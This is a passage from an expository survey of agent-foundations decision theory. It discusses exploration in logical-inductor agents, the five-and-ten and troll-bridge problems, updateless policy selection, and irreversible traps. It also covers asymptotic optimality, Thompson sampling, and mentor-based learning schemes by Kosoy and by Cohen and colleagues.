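where Pₙ(Aₙ = 5) is the market's probability, on round n, that the agent takes the 5. The agent still gets slightly more for taking the 10, but it gets far more if the market expected it to take the 5. This is essentially Newcomb's problem with a predictor that has exactly the same beliefs as the agent.

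Suppose the agent explores with ε = 0.01, so it takes its less favoured action on about 1% of rounds.

| The agent's usual action | Market's probability of the 5 | Utility of taking the 5 | Utility of taking the 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 5 | 0.99 | 0.104 | 0.109 |
| The 10 | 0.01 | 0.006 | 0.011 |

The 10 is better by 0.005 in both rows. The market can't predict which rounds the agent will explore on, so an exploratory action doesn't change the prediction for its round. An agent that usually takes the 5 therefore gets more utility on the rare rounds when it takes the 10, and it switches. The market then learns to expect the 10, and the agent's utility drops from 0.104 to 0.011. When the agent now explores by taking the 5, it gets only 0.006, which seems to confirm that switching was right.

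The agent ends up with about a tenth of what it could have had, although neither of its conditional expectations is wrong. With the prediction fixed, the 10 is worth 0.005 more on every round, so a defender of causal choice would say the agent acts correctly. But this agent uses evidential choice, which was supposed to favour the option that goes with the good prediction. It favours the 10 instead because it learns its conditional expectations from exploratory rounds, on which its action is no evidence about the prediction. Whether the agent has "recovered" depends on how one defines the best action, since the 10 is better on each round but a habit of taking the 5 is much better overall.

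A much more powerful predictor would remove the difficulty, because it could foresee the exploration. Taking the 5 while exploring would then yield 0.105 and taking the 10 while exploring would yield 0.010, so the agent would have good evidence for taking the 5.

The same failure occurs in a prisoner's dilemma against an opponent of similar power that tries to imitate the agent. Suppose each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. The imitator cooperates with probability q, its estimate of the chance that the agent will cooperate. The agent's expected payoff is then 2q if it cooperates and 1 + 2q if it defects.

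If the agent starts out cooperating, q is about 0.99. An exploratory defection earns 2.98 on average, compared with 1.98 for cooperating, so the agent learns to defect. The imitator gradually learns to defect too, and q falls to about 0.01, which cuts the agent's average payoff from about 2 per round to about 1. The agent never attributes this loss to its own switch to defecting, because its choice and the imitator's are independent within each round.

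### A troll that punishes exploration

In the next problem, exploration gives the agent misleading evidence about an action that would be good if the agent took it for reasons other than exploring. *Musings on Exploration* describes an agent that can stay on its side of a river, which is worth 0.5, or cross a bridge, which is worth 1. If the agent crosses because of its exploration rule, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets 0. The bridge is intact again in the next round.

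Suppose that on each round the agent explores with probability 0.02, tossing a fair coin to decide whether to cross. Otherwise it takes the action that looks better. It knows that staying is worth 0.5. It estimates the value of crossing by averaging the results of all its crossings and one imaginary crossing that represents its prior. The imaginary crossing is worth 0.4 for the pessimist and 0.6 for the optimist. Unless the optimist is unlucky at the start, we would expect roughly the following over 1,000 rounds.

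| | Pessimist (starts at 0.4) | Optimist (starts at 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Crossings by choice, all safe | 0 | 980 |
| Exploratory crossings, all disastrous | 10 | 10 |
| Rounds spent staying | 990 | 10 |
| Final estimate for crossing | 0.04 | 0.99 |
| Average utility per round | 0.495 | 0.985 |

Both agents explore forever at the same rate, but only the optimist also crosses by choice. The pessimist crosses only when it explores, so it never sees a crossing succeed, and exploring more would only reinforce its mistaken belief. The optimist has the same number of failed crossings, but they hardly affect its average. But if its failed crossings ever outnumber its successful ones, its estimate falls below 0.5 and it stops crossing by choice, after which every crossing fails. The chance of this is 1 in 98, by the gambler's-ruin formula used earlier.

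In a market, exploration normally costs the pessimists money, but here they profit from it because the bridge blows up on every exploratory crossing. Their low price for crossing is even correct as a conditional expectation, since anyone who learns that this agent is crossing should expect an explosion. But as in the cosmic-ray example, that expectation is no guide to what would happen if the agent chose to cross.

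*Musings on Exploration* argues that the problem is unfair, because one can design a similar troll against almost any method of exploration. Some methods overrate rarely tried actions and force the agent to try neglected ones, so the troll can wait for the forced trials. Others add a bonus for the information an action would provide, so the troll can blow up the bridge whenever the bonus for crossing is large. The essay at first made an exception for Thompson sampling, in which an agent draws one hypothesis at random according to its beliefs and acts as if it were true. A commenter objected that this method also randomises, and the author conceded that a troll could blow up the bridge whenever crossing was not the agent's highest-ranked action. Even a person might never learn to cross if the troll did this whenever she felt like trying something unusual.

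The essay compares exploration to the randomised trials that scientists use to find out what causes what. The troll takes away the agent's ability to experiment in this way, so the essay concludes that one shouldn't expect an agent to do well against it.

Abram Demski largely agrees in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021). He asks whether a problem makes crossing impossible for every agent or only for agents with certain starting beliefs. This troll defeats only agents that initially expect crossing to go badly, so he thinks it shows only that exploration can fail when the environment can detect it. He considers the problem much more serious in its logical version, in which even optimistic agents stop crossing.

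This troll would defeat optimists too if it also punished any agent that crossed without a record of successful crossings. No agent could then build such a record. But Demski points out that the agent would no longer seem to be making a mistake, since it would have no way to cross safely.

Even the limited weakness can keep an agent with a bad prior from recovering. The two agents above follow the same rule and explore equally often, but a difference of 0.2 in one imaginary observation determines which of them stays on the wrong side of the river for life. The troll is contrived, but milder versions aren't hard to find. For example, a dog that bites only nervous strangers will confirm the fears of any stranger who approaches it nervously.

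### A trial that never takes place

A predictor can also prevent an exploratory action from happening at all. In Parfit's hitchhiker, named after the philosopher Derek Parfit, a driver finds a traveller stranded in the desert. He will take her to town only if he predicts that she will pay him when they get there. Making this a repeated problem requires assuming that being left in the desert is very unpleasant but not fatal.

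Suppose an agent in the traveller's position gets 0 if the driver leaves it behind, 0.9 if it reaches town and pays, and 1 if it reaches town and doesn't pay. The driver predicts perfectly. The agent has always paid, but its exploration rule now requires it to try not paying the next time it is in town. The driver foresees this and leaves it in the desert. The trial is still due on the next round, so the driver leaves the agent there again. This repeats on every later round, so the agent never tries not paying and loses 0.9 each time. Researchers call this "stuck exploration".

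Tying the trial to a particular round is an easy way to get the agent unstuck. If the agent plans not to pay on round 500, it spends that round in the desert and gets a ride again on round 501. It still never learns what happens if it doesn't pay in town, because the driver only takes it there on rounds when it would pay. It may notice that it has paid every time it was in town, even though its rule sometimes called for not paying. An agent that uses evidential choice could infer from this that someone is predicting it. AIXI, which doesn't predict its own actions, would have more trouble inferring this.

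A commenter proposed that the agent choose its intention at random before the driver makes his prediction. It would then adjust the probability of each intention after each round, always keeping it between 0 and 1. The agent gets 0.9 on rounds when it intends to pay and 0 on the others, so it soon learns that intending to pay is better. It is now testing a plan that the driver can respond to, whereas before it was trying to test a single action in town.

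### Exploring from an earlier stage of the market

A similar change helps with Garrabrant's predictor. In *Predictable Exploration* (2017), Demski observes that ε-exploration shows what happens when the agent takes an action unpredictably. To learn what happens when it takes the action reliably, the agent has to explore in a way that others can predict.

However, if the agent's own market can also predict the exploration, it gives almost no probability to any action except the predicted one. Its conditional expectations for the other actions are then ratios of two tiny prices, which is the same problem as before.

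Demski's solution uses the same market at two stages. The choice is made by an early stage, which has run for only a few days and can't predict the exploratory draws, whereas a predictor that has run for longer can predict them. In Garrabrant's version of the five-and-ten problem, suppose the predictor uses the market's prices on day n, while the agent chooses with the prices from a much earlier day. By day n, the market can predict whether the agent will explore and which bill it will take. The agent therefore gets about 0.105 if it explores by taking the 5, and about 0.010 if it explores by taking the 10. After enough such results from previous rounds, the early stage chooses the 5.

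The agent must both explore and make its final choice in the early stage. If it explored early but then compared its actions using the prices from day n, those prices would already reflect what it was going to do.

Being easy to predict can be a disadvantage in games, since an opponent who can see that the agent will cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma may defect. Demski therefore has the early stage choose a policy for using the later, better-informed prices. One such policy, which he calls NicerBot, cooperates with a probability slightly higher than its estimate of the other player's probability of cooperating. If two NicerBots meet, each keeps raising its probability in response to the other until both cooperate.

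Some opponents will defect against NicerBot, including agents that use ordinary logical inductors to choose single actions. A shrewd player might also defect on purpose until the agent learned an even more generous policy.

### Choosing a whole policy

The full method appears in abramdemski (2017), in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*. On round n, the agent does the following:

1. It runs the market only up to day f(n), where f is a function that grows much more slowly than n, such as log n.
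2. It uses the prices from that day to estimate how much utility it would get from each policy on a list.
3. It usually adopts the policy with the highest estimate, but sometimes it explores by adopting one at random.
4. It runs the market up to day n and gives the prices to the policy, which picks the action.

The list of policies grows over time so that it eventually includes the best one. If it grew too quickly, most of the estimates would be inaccurate at any given time, and the policy that looked best would often be one the market had overrated. Traders could profit by betting against the top-ranked policies, and their bets would correct the estimates if the list grew slowly enough for the traders to keep up.

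The method solves the ordinary five-and-ten problem, because the agent explores policies that take the 10 and learns their value. It also works when the agent has more computing power than the predictor. Suppose the predictor can run the market only up to day g(n), which is earlier than n but well after f(n). The predictor can't work out everything the agent will know when it acts, but it can repeat the first three steps and see which policy the agent has adopted. In Newcomb's problem, the agent therefore does best to adopt a policy of taking only the opaque box, and it can learn this by exploring.

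Choosing a policy early can also help when the agent learns something that changes what it wants to do. In another of Garrabrant's examples, the agent sees a random bit bₙ, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and a very powerful predictor does not see it. The utility is

Uₙ = (Aₙ + bₙ × 100 × Qₙ(Aₙ = 5 | bₙ = 0)) / 1000,

where Qₙ is the predictor's probability. If the bit is 1, the agent gets a large reward for being predicted to take the 5 if the bit had been 0.

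An agent that sees a 0 has no reason to take the 5, because the large reward isn't available on that round. An agent that sees a 1 can't change what it would have done after a 0. So the agent always takes the 10 and gets 0.010. If it took the 5 after a 0 and the 10 after a 1, it would get 0.005 half the time and 0.110 the other half, an average of 0.0575. It could see the advantage of this policy before it knew the bit.

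Garrabrant compares this to keeping a secret. If someone behaves the same way whether or not she has something to hide, she may sometimes suffer socially for it, but when she does have a secret, others can't learn about it from her behaviour.

In updateless choice, an agent picks the policy that looks best before some information arrives, then sticks to it. The agent can still learn and use the information, but only as its policy specifies. A Bayesian agent can choose this way by going back to its prior. A logical inductor has no comparable set of beliefs to return to, so policy selection uses an early stage of the inductor's market instead.

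None of this helps a pessimistic agent at the troll's bridge, because the troll can respond to exploration of policies just as it did to exploration of actions. The early stage initially favors policies that stay, so the agent crosses only when it explores, and every result confirms its low expectations of crossing.

### How early the market should choose

If the choice comes too late, a predictor can't follow it, or the agent already knows information it would have been better to ignore. If the choice comes too early, the market has learned too little to choose well. For example, if the market's beliefs first become sensible on day 1,000, a choice made before then is likely to be poor.

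| Day on which the market chooses, f(n) | First round on which its beliefs are sensible | Day a predictor must get past to follow the choice on round 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| n/2 | 2,000 | 500,000 |
| √n | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
| log₂ n | about 10³⁰¹ | 20 |

If f grows very slowly, even weak predictors can follow the agent's choice, but recovery may take too long to be practical. Demski considers this a real trade-off and says his method gives no guidance on how to choose f. He calls it a "dirty trick", though one that solves more problems than any other he knows.

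A bad prior can therefore do more damage here than in an ordinary market. By round 1,000,000, market prices may reflect a million days of evidence, but with f(n) = log₂ n, the agent follows a policy chosen using the prices from day 20. If a few wealthy traders with absurd opinions still controlled prices on that day, the agent would act on those opinions even if later prices no longer reflected them.

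The damage would be limited if the early market knew how little it knew. It could then adopt the policy of doing whatever looked best to the later market, and make an exception only where it had good reason to. But as Demski notes in *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* (2019), the theory of logical induction guarantees essentially nothing about the quality of a market's beliefs at such an early stage. That includes its beliefs about its own reliability. (UDT is updateless decision theory, the general theory behind this kind of choice.)

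Demski also sees a problem when several such agents meet. Each would like to commit to a policy before the others do, so that they have to adapt to it. A policy is harder to choose than a single action, yet each agent has a reason to choose one with as little thought as possible. Demski calls the result "a race to make the most uninformed decision". The agents also have no reason to share the same early beliefs, so they may commit to policies that work badly together.

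In a much later comment on the 2017 discussion thread, Richard Ngo asked whether another stage would help. A very early market could decide how to use a somewhat later one, which would decide how to use the prices on day n. Martín Soto, who had worked on such schemes with Demski, replied that extra stages give more protection from unwanted information but leave the first decision to a market that knows even less. He thinks the problem has no general solution, because an agent can know which information to ignore only if it has already thought about that information, and so learned too much, or happened to start with the right prior. Demski's answer was that designers should try to respect human intuitions about what to ignore.

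In *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, Soto makes a broader case against relying on updateless choice. Eliezer Yudkowsky objected there that an updateless agent never needs to avoid learning anything, because it responds to new information as its past self would have wanted. Soto agreed but said that the difficulty remains, because the past self has to use a prior that may be wrong to decide which information should affect later actions.

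Another commenter suggested a compromise in which the agent updates on the results of its own computations but not on its observations. It could then correct its mathematical mistakes and would have no reason to avoid thinking. The commenter accepted that such an agent would lose some of the benefits of updateless choice. Soto doubted that one can always separate computations from observations, and pointed out that other agents might still gain by committing before doing the computations.

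### The search for a thin prior

The early stage is meant to provide a set of beliefs that is uninformed about the right things and sensible about everything else. In *Open problem*, Benson-Tilsen calls this a thin logical prior and sets out what it would have to do.

- It must not take in new logical facts as the agent spends more time computing it. Otherwise the agent's later choices could conflict with its earlier ones.
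- It must know enough about the consequences of different policies to choose well between them.
- It must let the agent benefit from later computations, by choosing policies that use their results.

It may contain some logical facts from the start. The agent will simply be unable to make updateless choices about those facts.

A thin prior also differs from what Benson-Tilsen calls a small prior, a limited set of beliefs that the agent works out once and then uses to decide everything else, including what to compute next. An agent with a small prior probably wouldn't want to change its way of choosing, but only in a trivial sense, since it does whatever seemed best at one moment. Knowing this barely helps predict how the agent will behave. Benson-Tilsen would accept a small prior if people understood it well and it contained enough information for the agent to learn from later computations.

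A logical inductor doesn't meet the first requirement, because its traders learn logical facts without any explicit update that one could undo. On day 10, the market assigns a probability of about one half to the 10¹⁰⁰th binary digit of π being 0. By day 10¹⁰⁰, the traders have had time to calculate the digit, and the probability is close to 0 or 1. The market provides no way to find the probabilities it would have assigned if the calculation had come out the other way.

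*A failed attempt at updatelessness using universal inductors* explains why using a universal inductor doesn't avoid this. A universal inductor is a related kind of market that predicts sequences of bits without being told that they have anything to do with mathematics. A short program can generate the digits of π, but a sequence that matches π for a long time and then departs from it is much more complex. A powerful universal inductor that has seen enough digits therefore predicts that the rest will match π too, even if nobody has told it what the sequence is.

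A commenter on Benson-Tilsen's post raised a further worry about leaving decisions to an early market. Some traders might predict badly on purpose to influence what the agent does, so the market might be untrustworthy even after it had learned every logical fact that people know. Benson-Tilsen suspects that what counts as a good thin prior depends partly on human judgement, which would make it hard to define mathematically. The commenter agreed, but thought it should at least be possible to find a prior that isn't actively bad.

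In 2019 Demski wrote that nobody had found a thin prior. *UDT1.01 Logical Inductors and Implicit Beliefs* explores a different way to use an early inductor. An ordinary inductor has something like a table of probabilities that gets longer every day. In "query mode", it would instead have a procedure for answering questions from its future self, including questions about bits far beyond the end of the table. The procedure could spend more time on later bits, for example in proportion to their position in the sequence. The time limit is delicate to set, because with enough time the early inductor could calculate the digit of π it was supposed to be uncertain about.

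## When an exploratory action cannot be undone

The troll's bridge is restored each round, so an agent loses at most one round's utility each time it explores there. If the bridge stayed down, a single exploratory crossing could also prevent every later crossing. Exploration can still correct a false belief then, but it can also do lasting harm to an agent that was right to think an action was bad.

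### Two environments that look the same

Suppose an agent has only ever taken the 5 and has received a reward of 0.5 each time. In one environment, taking the 10 gives a reward of 1 each time. In the other, the 10 is a trap. If the agent takes it once, it gets 0 on that round and every later round. As long as the agent keeps taking the 5, it gets 0.5 per round in both environments.

| | The 10 is safe | The 10 is a trap |
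|---|---|---|
| The agent never takes the 10 | Loses 0.5 every round | Loses nothing |
| The agent takes the 10 at some point | Can take it from then on and lose nothing more | Loses 0.5 every round from then on |

Let q be the probability that the agent ever takes the 10. This probability is the same in both environments because the agent sees the same evidence in both until it takes the 10. Its long-run average loss per round is therefore at least 0.5 × (1 − q) if the 10 is safe and 0.5 × q if it is a trap. Whatever q is, one of these is at least 0.25. More computing power or a better learning rule doesn't help. A very patient Bayesian takes the 10 if it thinks a trap is less than 50% likely, so its prior determines its choice before any evidence arrives.

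Kosoy (2019) notes in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* that theorists usually avoid the problem of traps, or mistakes that cannot be undone, in one of two ways. Some assume that there are no traps. Others divide time into episodes and either reset the environment after each one or judge the agent only by what it could still achieve from its current state. By that last standard, an agent can fall into a trap and still count as a good learner. Algorithms that meet it in a wide enough range of environments eventually enter every trap they encounter, so they are unsuitable for tasks such as flying a spaceship or performing surgery.

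### Agents that try everything

An agent is asymptotically optimal if it eventually does as well as is still possible from its current situation, so an agent in an inescapable trap qualifies automatically. But *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves that an agent guaranteed to be asymptotically optimal in every computable environment will almost certainly be destroyed or incapacitated in a dangerous one.

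The theorem also assumes that, in the true environment, the agent can never reach a position from which it can expect close to the maximum reward forever after. The paper calls this assumption No Heaven. Individual rewards can still reach the maximum, even infinitely often.

The proof resembles Orseau's argument about AIXI. Suppose an agent passes a door repeatedly but opens it only nine times. Some computable environment behaves exactly like the real one until the tenth opening, then gives the maximum reward forever. The agent has the same evidence in both environments, so it acts the same way in both. In the second, each time it passes the door, it could open it and get the maximum reward forever, but it never does. The gap between its reward and the best achievable reward never closes, so the agent isn't asymptotically optimal.

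The same reasoning applies to any number of openings, any computable plan of action, and any recurring situation that a program can recognise. An asymptotically optimal agent must therefore try every such plan in every such situation infinitely often. If one of these plans has at least a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying the agent each time, the agent's chance of surviving 10,000 attempts is at most about 1 in 22,000, and its chance of surviving infinitely many is zero.

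The agent can avoid destroying itself only if it loses the opportunity to. Cohen and colleagues call an agent that can no longer destroy itself "incapacitated", because for a capable agent in the real world, losing that ability means losing a great deal of power. They compare it to a mental hospital patient whom the staff won't trust with a pen.

The theorem covers any event, not only the agent's destruction. With probability one, the event either happens or becomes inaccessible. For agents that meet only the weaker standard, where the average gap shrinks to zero, the event may remain possible without ever happening, but the recognisable opportunities for it can't keep making up a fixed share of rounds.

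Market-based agents with forced exploration have the same problem. Under density-zero exploration, they explore less and less often but never stop. Demski points out in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* that an agent forced to explore would eventually press a button that destroys the world.

A commenter on *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, a forum post presenting the paper, objected that real agents know more than the theorem allows. The commenter argued that an agent that must do well in every computable universe has to prepare for the laws of physics changing tomorrow, while a person knows they won't change and so can do well without trying everything. The post's author, who co-wrote the paper, replied that a person is only pretty sure of this, and that more realistic kinds of uncertainty still force a choice between giving up knowledge and risking destruction.

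The commenter is right about the theorem. Its proof depends on environments in which opening a door for the tenth time leads to heaven, and it doesn't apply to an agent that can rule these out. But the two environments with the 5 and the 10 are enough to create the dilemma, and they contain nothing so strange. One of the paper's authors faced it as a child, when he wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he might be missing out on something enormous.

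### Thompson sampling

A Thompson sampler draws a hypothesis at random according to its beliefs, acts on it for a while, and then draws again, so it needs no separate exploration rule.

*Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) studies a version of Thompson sampling in which the agent acts on each hypothesis it draws for one "effective horizon", enough rounds to contain nearly all the discounted value of the future. With γ = 0.99, about 300 rounds contain 95% of that value. The required share rises towards 100% over time, so the horizon gets longer. Keeping the same hypothesis for this long lets the agent finish plans that yield reward only after many rounds.

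The paper proves that if the true environment is on the agent's list, the expected gap between the value of its policy and the best attainable value shrinks to zero. The agent can still make serious mistakes forever, as long as their probability shrinks to zero. In one of the paper's examples, the agent never stops testing a two-step detour that might have started to pay off since it last tried. After the first step it would do better to turn back, but it has committed to the hypothesis that the detour pays off, so it takes the second step as well.

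A Thompson sampler escapes the dogmatic prior described earlier, in which punishing hypotheses outweigh the rest by 19 to 1. AIXI averages over all the hypotheses, but this agent draws one and acts as if it were true for 300 rounds before drawing again. The odds can't change while the agent follows its old policy, so each draw has a 5% chance of selecting a hypothesis without punishment. On average, it takes 20 draws, or roughly 6,000 rounds, before the agent tries something else. Any reward it then receives refutes every punishing hypothesis. Leike takes results like this to show that Bayesian methods can have guarantees that don't depend on a lucky prior.

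If the punishment is real, however, the same draw ruins the agent. Leike and colleagues accept that asymptotic optimality gives an agent no reason to avoid traps, and that an asymptotically optimal agent has to explore them all in case one contains treasure. Thompson sampling only tries actions that would be best under some hypothesis, so with a short list of hypotheses it may leave a pointless and dangerous action alone. But if the list includes all computable environments, every action leads to heaven under some hypothesis.

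Thompson sampling can also lead to high regret when no action is dangerous. Suppose one lever always gives a reward of 0.995, and exactly one of 1,000 others gives 1 while the rest give 0. With γ = 0.99 and no idea which lever gives 1, a Bayesian planner stays with the first lever and accumulates 5 units of regret over 1,000 rounds. A Thompson sampler searches for the lever that gives 1, and its regret is about 500 by Leike and colleagues' formula.

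The paper's limit on regret requires the assumption that the agent can recover from its mistakes. Suppose one agent follows the worst possible policy for t − 1 rounds and then switches to the best one, while another follows the best one throughout. The environment is recoverable if the difference between what the two can expect from round t onwards shrinks to zero as t grows. In a recoverable environment, the Thompson sampler's average regret per round also shrinks to zero, provided that its discounting meets certain conditions, including that its effective horizon grows more slowly than the number of rounds that have passed.

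The definition of recoverability excludes even some harmless environments. Suppose the agent can always get back to a spot that gives a reward of 1 per round, but the walk takes ten rounds and gives no reward. With a fixed γ of 0.99, the agent loses nearly 10% of its discounted future reward by making the walk, however late it happens, so the environment doesn't count as recoverable. It does count if the agent looks further ahead as it gets older, because the ten rounds then make up a shrinking share of the discounted future.

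### Exploring only when it seems worth the risk

*Musings on Exploration* argues that agents shouldn't have exploration rules, because such a rule would eventually make them launch a nuclear arsenal, fly downward when already near the ground, or overwrite their own source code with random bits. An agent should experiment only if it believes the action is not a trap and the information will be worth more than what it gives up to get it. Demski calls this VOI-exploration, for "value of information".

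Suppose a very patient agent gets 0.5 per round from a safe action and has never tried another one. It thinks there is a probability g that the new action pays 1 per round from then on, and a probability p that it is a trap that leaves the agent with 0 per round forever. Otherwise the action is worthless but harmless. Trying it changes the agent's expected utility in every later round by 0.5g − 0.5p, so the trial is worthwhile only if g is greater than p. An ε-exploring agent eventually tries the action even if it thinks p is a hundred times g.

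An agent of this kind may stop experimenting altogether. Cohen and colleagues describe a Bayesian agent with γ = 0.9 and two actions, one of which always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives 0 until some unknown round and 1 from then on, but the agent assigns a 50% probability to that round never coming. At the start, trying the second action raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to about 0.59. If it tries the second action on round 100 and gets 0, it assigns only a 1 in 103 probability to the action ever giving a reward. Another trial would then lower the expected value to 0.455 or less, so the agent stops trying the action. If the rewards begin on round 150, it never discovers them. Cohen and colleagues consider this behaviour reasonable, given what happens to agents that never stop experimenting.

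When a commenter on the forum post asked why the paper doesn't simply recommend Bayesian planning, its author gave the familiar answer that everything would then depend on the prior.

*Musings on Exploration* concedes that a planner with a dogmatic prior may stay paranoid forever, but expects this to be rare once an agent understands its world. A false belief that an action is a trap persists only if the agent cannot get evidence about it without taking that action. For example, people can learn about nuclear war from small tests in uninhabited places, and about a dangerous particle accelerator from experiments at lower energies.

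Kosoy objected in a comment that a "malignant" hypothesis, which predicts well until it can mislead the agent, would give no warning before the critical moment. Her objection concerns undetected traps more than imaginary ones, so it does little to weaken the essay's case against paranoia. But it gives reason to doubt that an agent can find every real trap by careful study.

### What counts as a trap

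In the same comment, Kosoy points out that whether an agent faces a trap depends on how one divides its uncertainty into hypotheses. Suppose action A leads to heaven with probability 70% and to hell with probability 30%, while action B gives each a probability of 50%. If this is a single hypothesis about a random world, the agent should take A. It may end up in hell, but it has made no mistake and has nothing to learn.

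Now suppose the outcomes were fixed in advance and the percentages only describe the agent's ignorance. There are then four possible worlds, and if the two outcomes are independent, there is a 15% chance that A leads to hell and B to heaven, which makes A a trap. An agent that knew which world it was in would reach heaven 85% of the time, compared with 70% for an agent that always takes A, so always taking A now has an expected regret of 0.15. The Bayesian agent has the same beliefs about the outcome of each action in both descriptions and makes the same choice.

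Physics might provide a real example of a trap. If quantum events only seem random and a deeper theory could predict them, a strategy that looks optimal to someone who knows only quantum theory might look suicidal to someone who knows the deeper theory. Kosoy concludes that designers can realistically ask for an agent that acts optimally according to the designers' current beliefs, but not for one that will almost certainly deal with every trap. This goal is sensible if the designers' beliefs are good, but it doesn't protect against poor ones.

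### Two conjectures about market-based agents

The market-based agents in the earlier sections can't weigh the value of information, because they judge each round by its own utility and ignore later rounds. *Musings on Exploration* recommends giving them a total utility over all rounds, as AIXI has. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), Demski sketches an agent of this kind. It has no exploration rule, and it forms its counterfactual expectations as separate beliefs, without computing them from conditional probabilities. He suggests two results that one might prove about it:

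- The weak version assumes that the market is almost certain there are no traps, and that there really are none. The agent should then learn to act well.
- The strong version assumes nothing about the market's early beliefs. The agent should explore everything it needs to, except where it thinks the risk is too great, so that a belief in traps is the only thing that can stop it from learning.

Both results would also require that the agent care almost as much about the future as about the present, get enough information about its utility, and probably not face anything like Newcomb's problem. Demski posed both as open questions.

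Kosoy replied that something like the absence of traps is clearly enough to make learning possible in infra-Bayesianism, her theory of agents whose hypotheses may only partly describe the world. In her simplest example, time is divided into episodes and nothing carries over from one to the next, so the agent can treat a finite list of hypotheses like the arms of a bandit. This makes the weak version more plausible, but the bandit algorithm in her example explores by design, while Demski's agent would have to find its own reasons to explore.

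Even a proof of the strong version wouldn't help an agent with a dogmatic prior, because the agent's false belief in traps would still be an obstacle.

### Asking for help

An agent that can't safely test an action may be able to watch someone who knows more. In Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning, on each round the agent either acts itself or lets an adviser act and observes what the adviser does. The adviser must never enter a trap and must take the best long-term action with at least some small probability ε in every situation, but may otherwise be quite incompetent. In a bandit problem, where every action is safe, an adviser who picks arms at random meets both conditions.

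The agent has a finite list of hypotheses, each describing both the environment and how the adviser behaves in it, and it drops any hypothesis whose probability falls below a set threshold. It uses a form of Thompson sampling, but before each action it checks whether the adviser might take that action in this situation under every remaining hypothesis. If so, the action is safe and the agent takes it. If not, it delegates to the adviser.

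Suppose the agent again chooses between the 5 and the 10, and thinks the 10 is equally likely to be safe or a trap. It expects the adviser to take the 10 a tenth of the time if it is safe and never if it is a trap. Once the adviser takes the 10, the agent knows the 10 is safe. If the adviser takes the 5 on the first 44 delegated rounds, the probability that the 10 is safe falls below 1%. With a threshold of 1%, the agent then drops that hypothesis and stops asking the adviser.

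Kosoy proves that the agent's total regret grows no faster than the 3/4 power of its effective lifetime, 1/(1 − γ), and the number of delegations typically grows with the 1/4 power. If the lifetime becomes 10,000 times longer, the limit on regret becomes 1,000 times larger and the number of delegations about ten times larger. The share of value lost to mistakes therefore shrinks towards zero, even in environments with traps. However, the proof covers only finite lists of environments, each with finitely many states that the agent can observe, and the designer has to set the agent's parameters in advance for a particular γ.

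Cohen and colleagues propose Mentee, an agent for general computable environments. It plans like an ordinary Bayesian, but a mentor chooses the action whenever it explores. The more information the agent expects to gain from the mentor, the more likely it is to defer. If the true environment and the mentor's policy are both among its hypotheses, and its effective horizon stays bounded, the probability of deferring falls to zero and its expected reward ends up at least as high as the mentor's. The mentor doesn't have to be an expert, but the designer has to trust her not to do anything disastrous. She protects Mentee only while it explores, so it can still fall into a trap when acting on its own beliefs.

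Cohen and colleagues tested Mentee on a 10 × 10 grid in which each cell had a 20% chance of holding a trap that gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor knew where the traps were, avoided them, and otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee did better than its mentor and three agents designed to be asymptotically optimal, including a Thompson sampler. Those three agents explored until they fell into traps. Mentee deferred to its mentor on about 7% of steps.

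Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, also try to make the agent's own choices safe. Their agent collects hypotheses, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability exceeds a threshold such as 95%. It then picks the policy with the highest worst-case value across those hypotheses. The agent also samples one hypothesis about the world and one about the mentor, and asks the mentor if the mentor's value under those two hypotheses exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin.

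This agent has the same two guarantees as Mentee, and a third about safety. With a suitable set of hypotheses and enough pessimism, it will probably never cause an event that has not happened before, even if the designers couldn't have said which events they feared. This guarantee doesn't depend on the mentor's skill or caution, but it offers little protection if she is careless, because she may still cause such an event herself. No computer could run the agent exactly as defined.

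A mentor can also help such an agent overcome a dogmatic prior. Suppose again that the agent gives 95% probability to the punishing hypotheses, and that it expects 0.1 from its old policy and 0.6 from the mentor if there is no punishment. It draws an unpunishing hypothesis 5% of the time. If the random margin is uniform between 0 and 2, it falls below the difference of 0.5 a quarter of the time, so the agent asks on about one round in 80. As soon as the mentor departs from the old policy and gets any reward, the punishing hypotheses are refuted, and the agent has taken no risk on its own initiative. But if the mentor believes in the same punishment and always follows the old policy, the agent will never discover its error by asking her.

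## Learning what an untaken action would have done

A mentor can show an agent what an action does by taking it. If nobody takes the action, the agent has only its own beliefs about it. The market-based agents described so far calculate those beliefs from conditional probabilities. Conditional contracts are refunded when the action isn't taken, so a false belief about it can last forever. An agent could instead hold beliefs about untaken actions directly, as separate claims with their own prices, but it would still need a way to find out when those claims are wrong.

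### A belief with one firm rule

Abram Demski proposes beliefs of this kind in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*. He adds a "basic counterfactual" to the agent's language, written C(A|B) and read as "if B were true, A would be true". It has one firm axiom:

C(A|B) & B → A.

The axiom requires an agent's counterfactual for the action it takes to match what happened. Suppose the agent believes it would get 1 by taking the 10. If it takes the 10 and gets 0.3, that belief is false, but if it takes the 5, the axiom does not limit what it can believe about the 10.

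Demski compares this with the axioms of probability, which require the probability of "not A" to be one minus the probability of A but don't determine how likely A is. He likewise wants a few coherence rules for counterfactuals but no official procedure for finding the true ones. He credits this approach to Sam Eisenstat.

*Counterfactual Decision Theory* (2023), a philosophy paper, also defends judging an action by what would probably happen if the agent took it, which it distinguishes from judging the action by its effects. For example, if two people press switches and either switch alone would light the same lamp, one of them may cause the lamp to light even though it would have lit without her.

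A logical inductor can include basic counterfactuals among the statements its traders bet on. The agent then takes the action with the highest counterfactual expectation, without using an exploration rule.

This doesn't remove an entrenched belief about the 10 in the five-and-ten problem. As long as the agent takes the 5, the axiom never applies to that belief, so wealthy pessimists can keep it in place. The belief is now separate from the conditional probabilities, but the agent still has to take the 10 to test it.

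### Two traders at Newcomb's boxes

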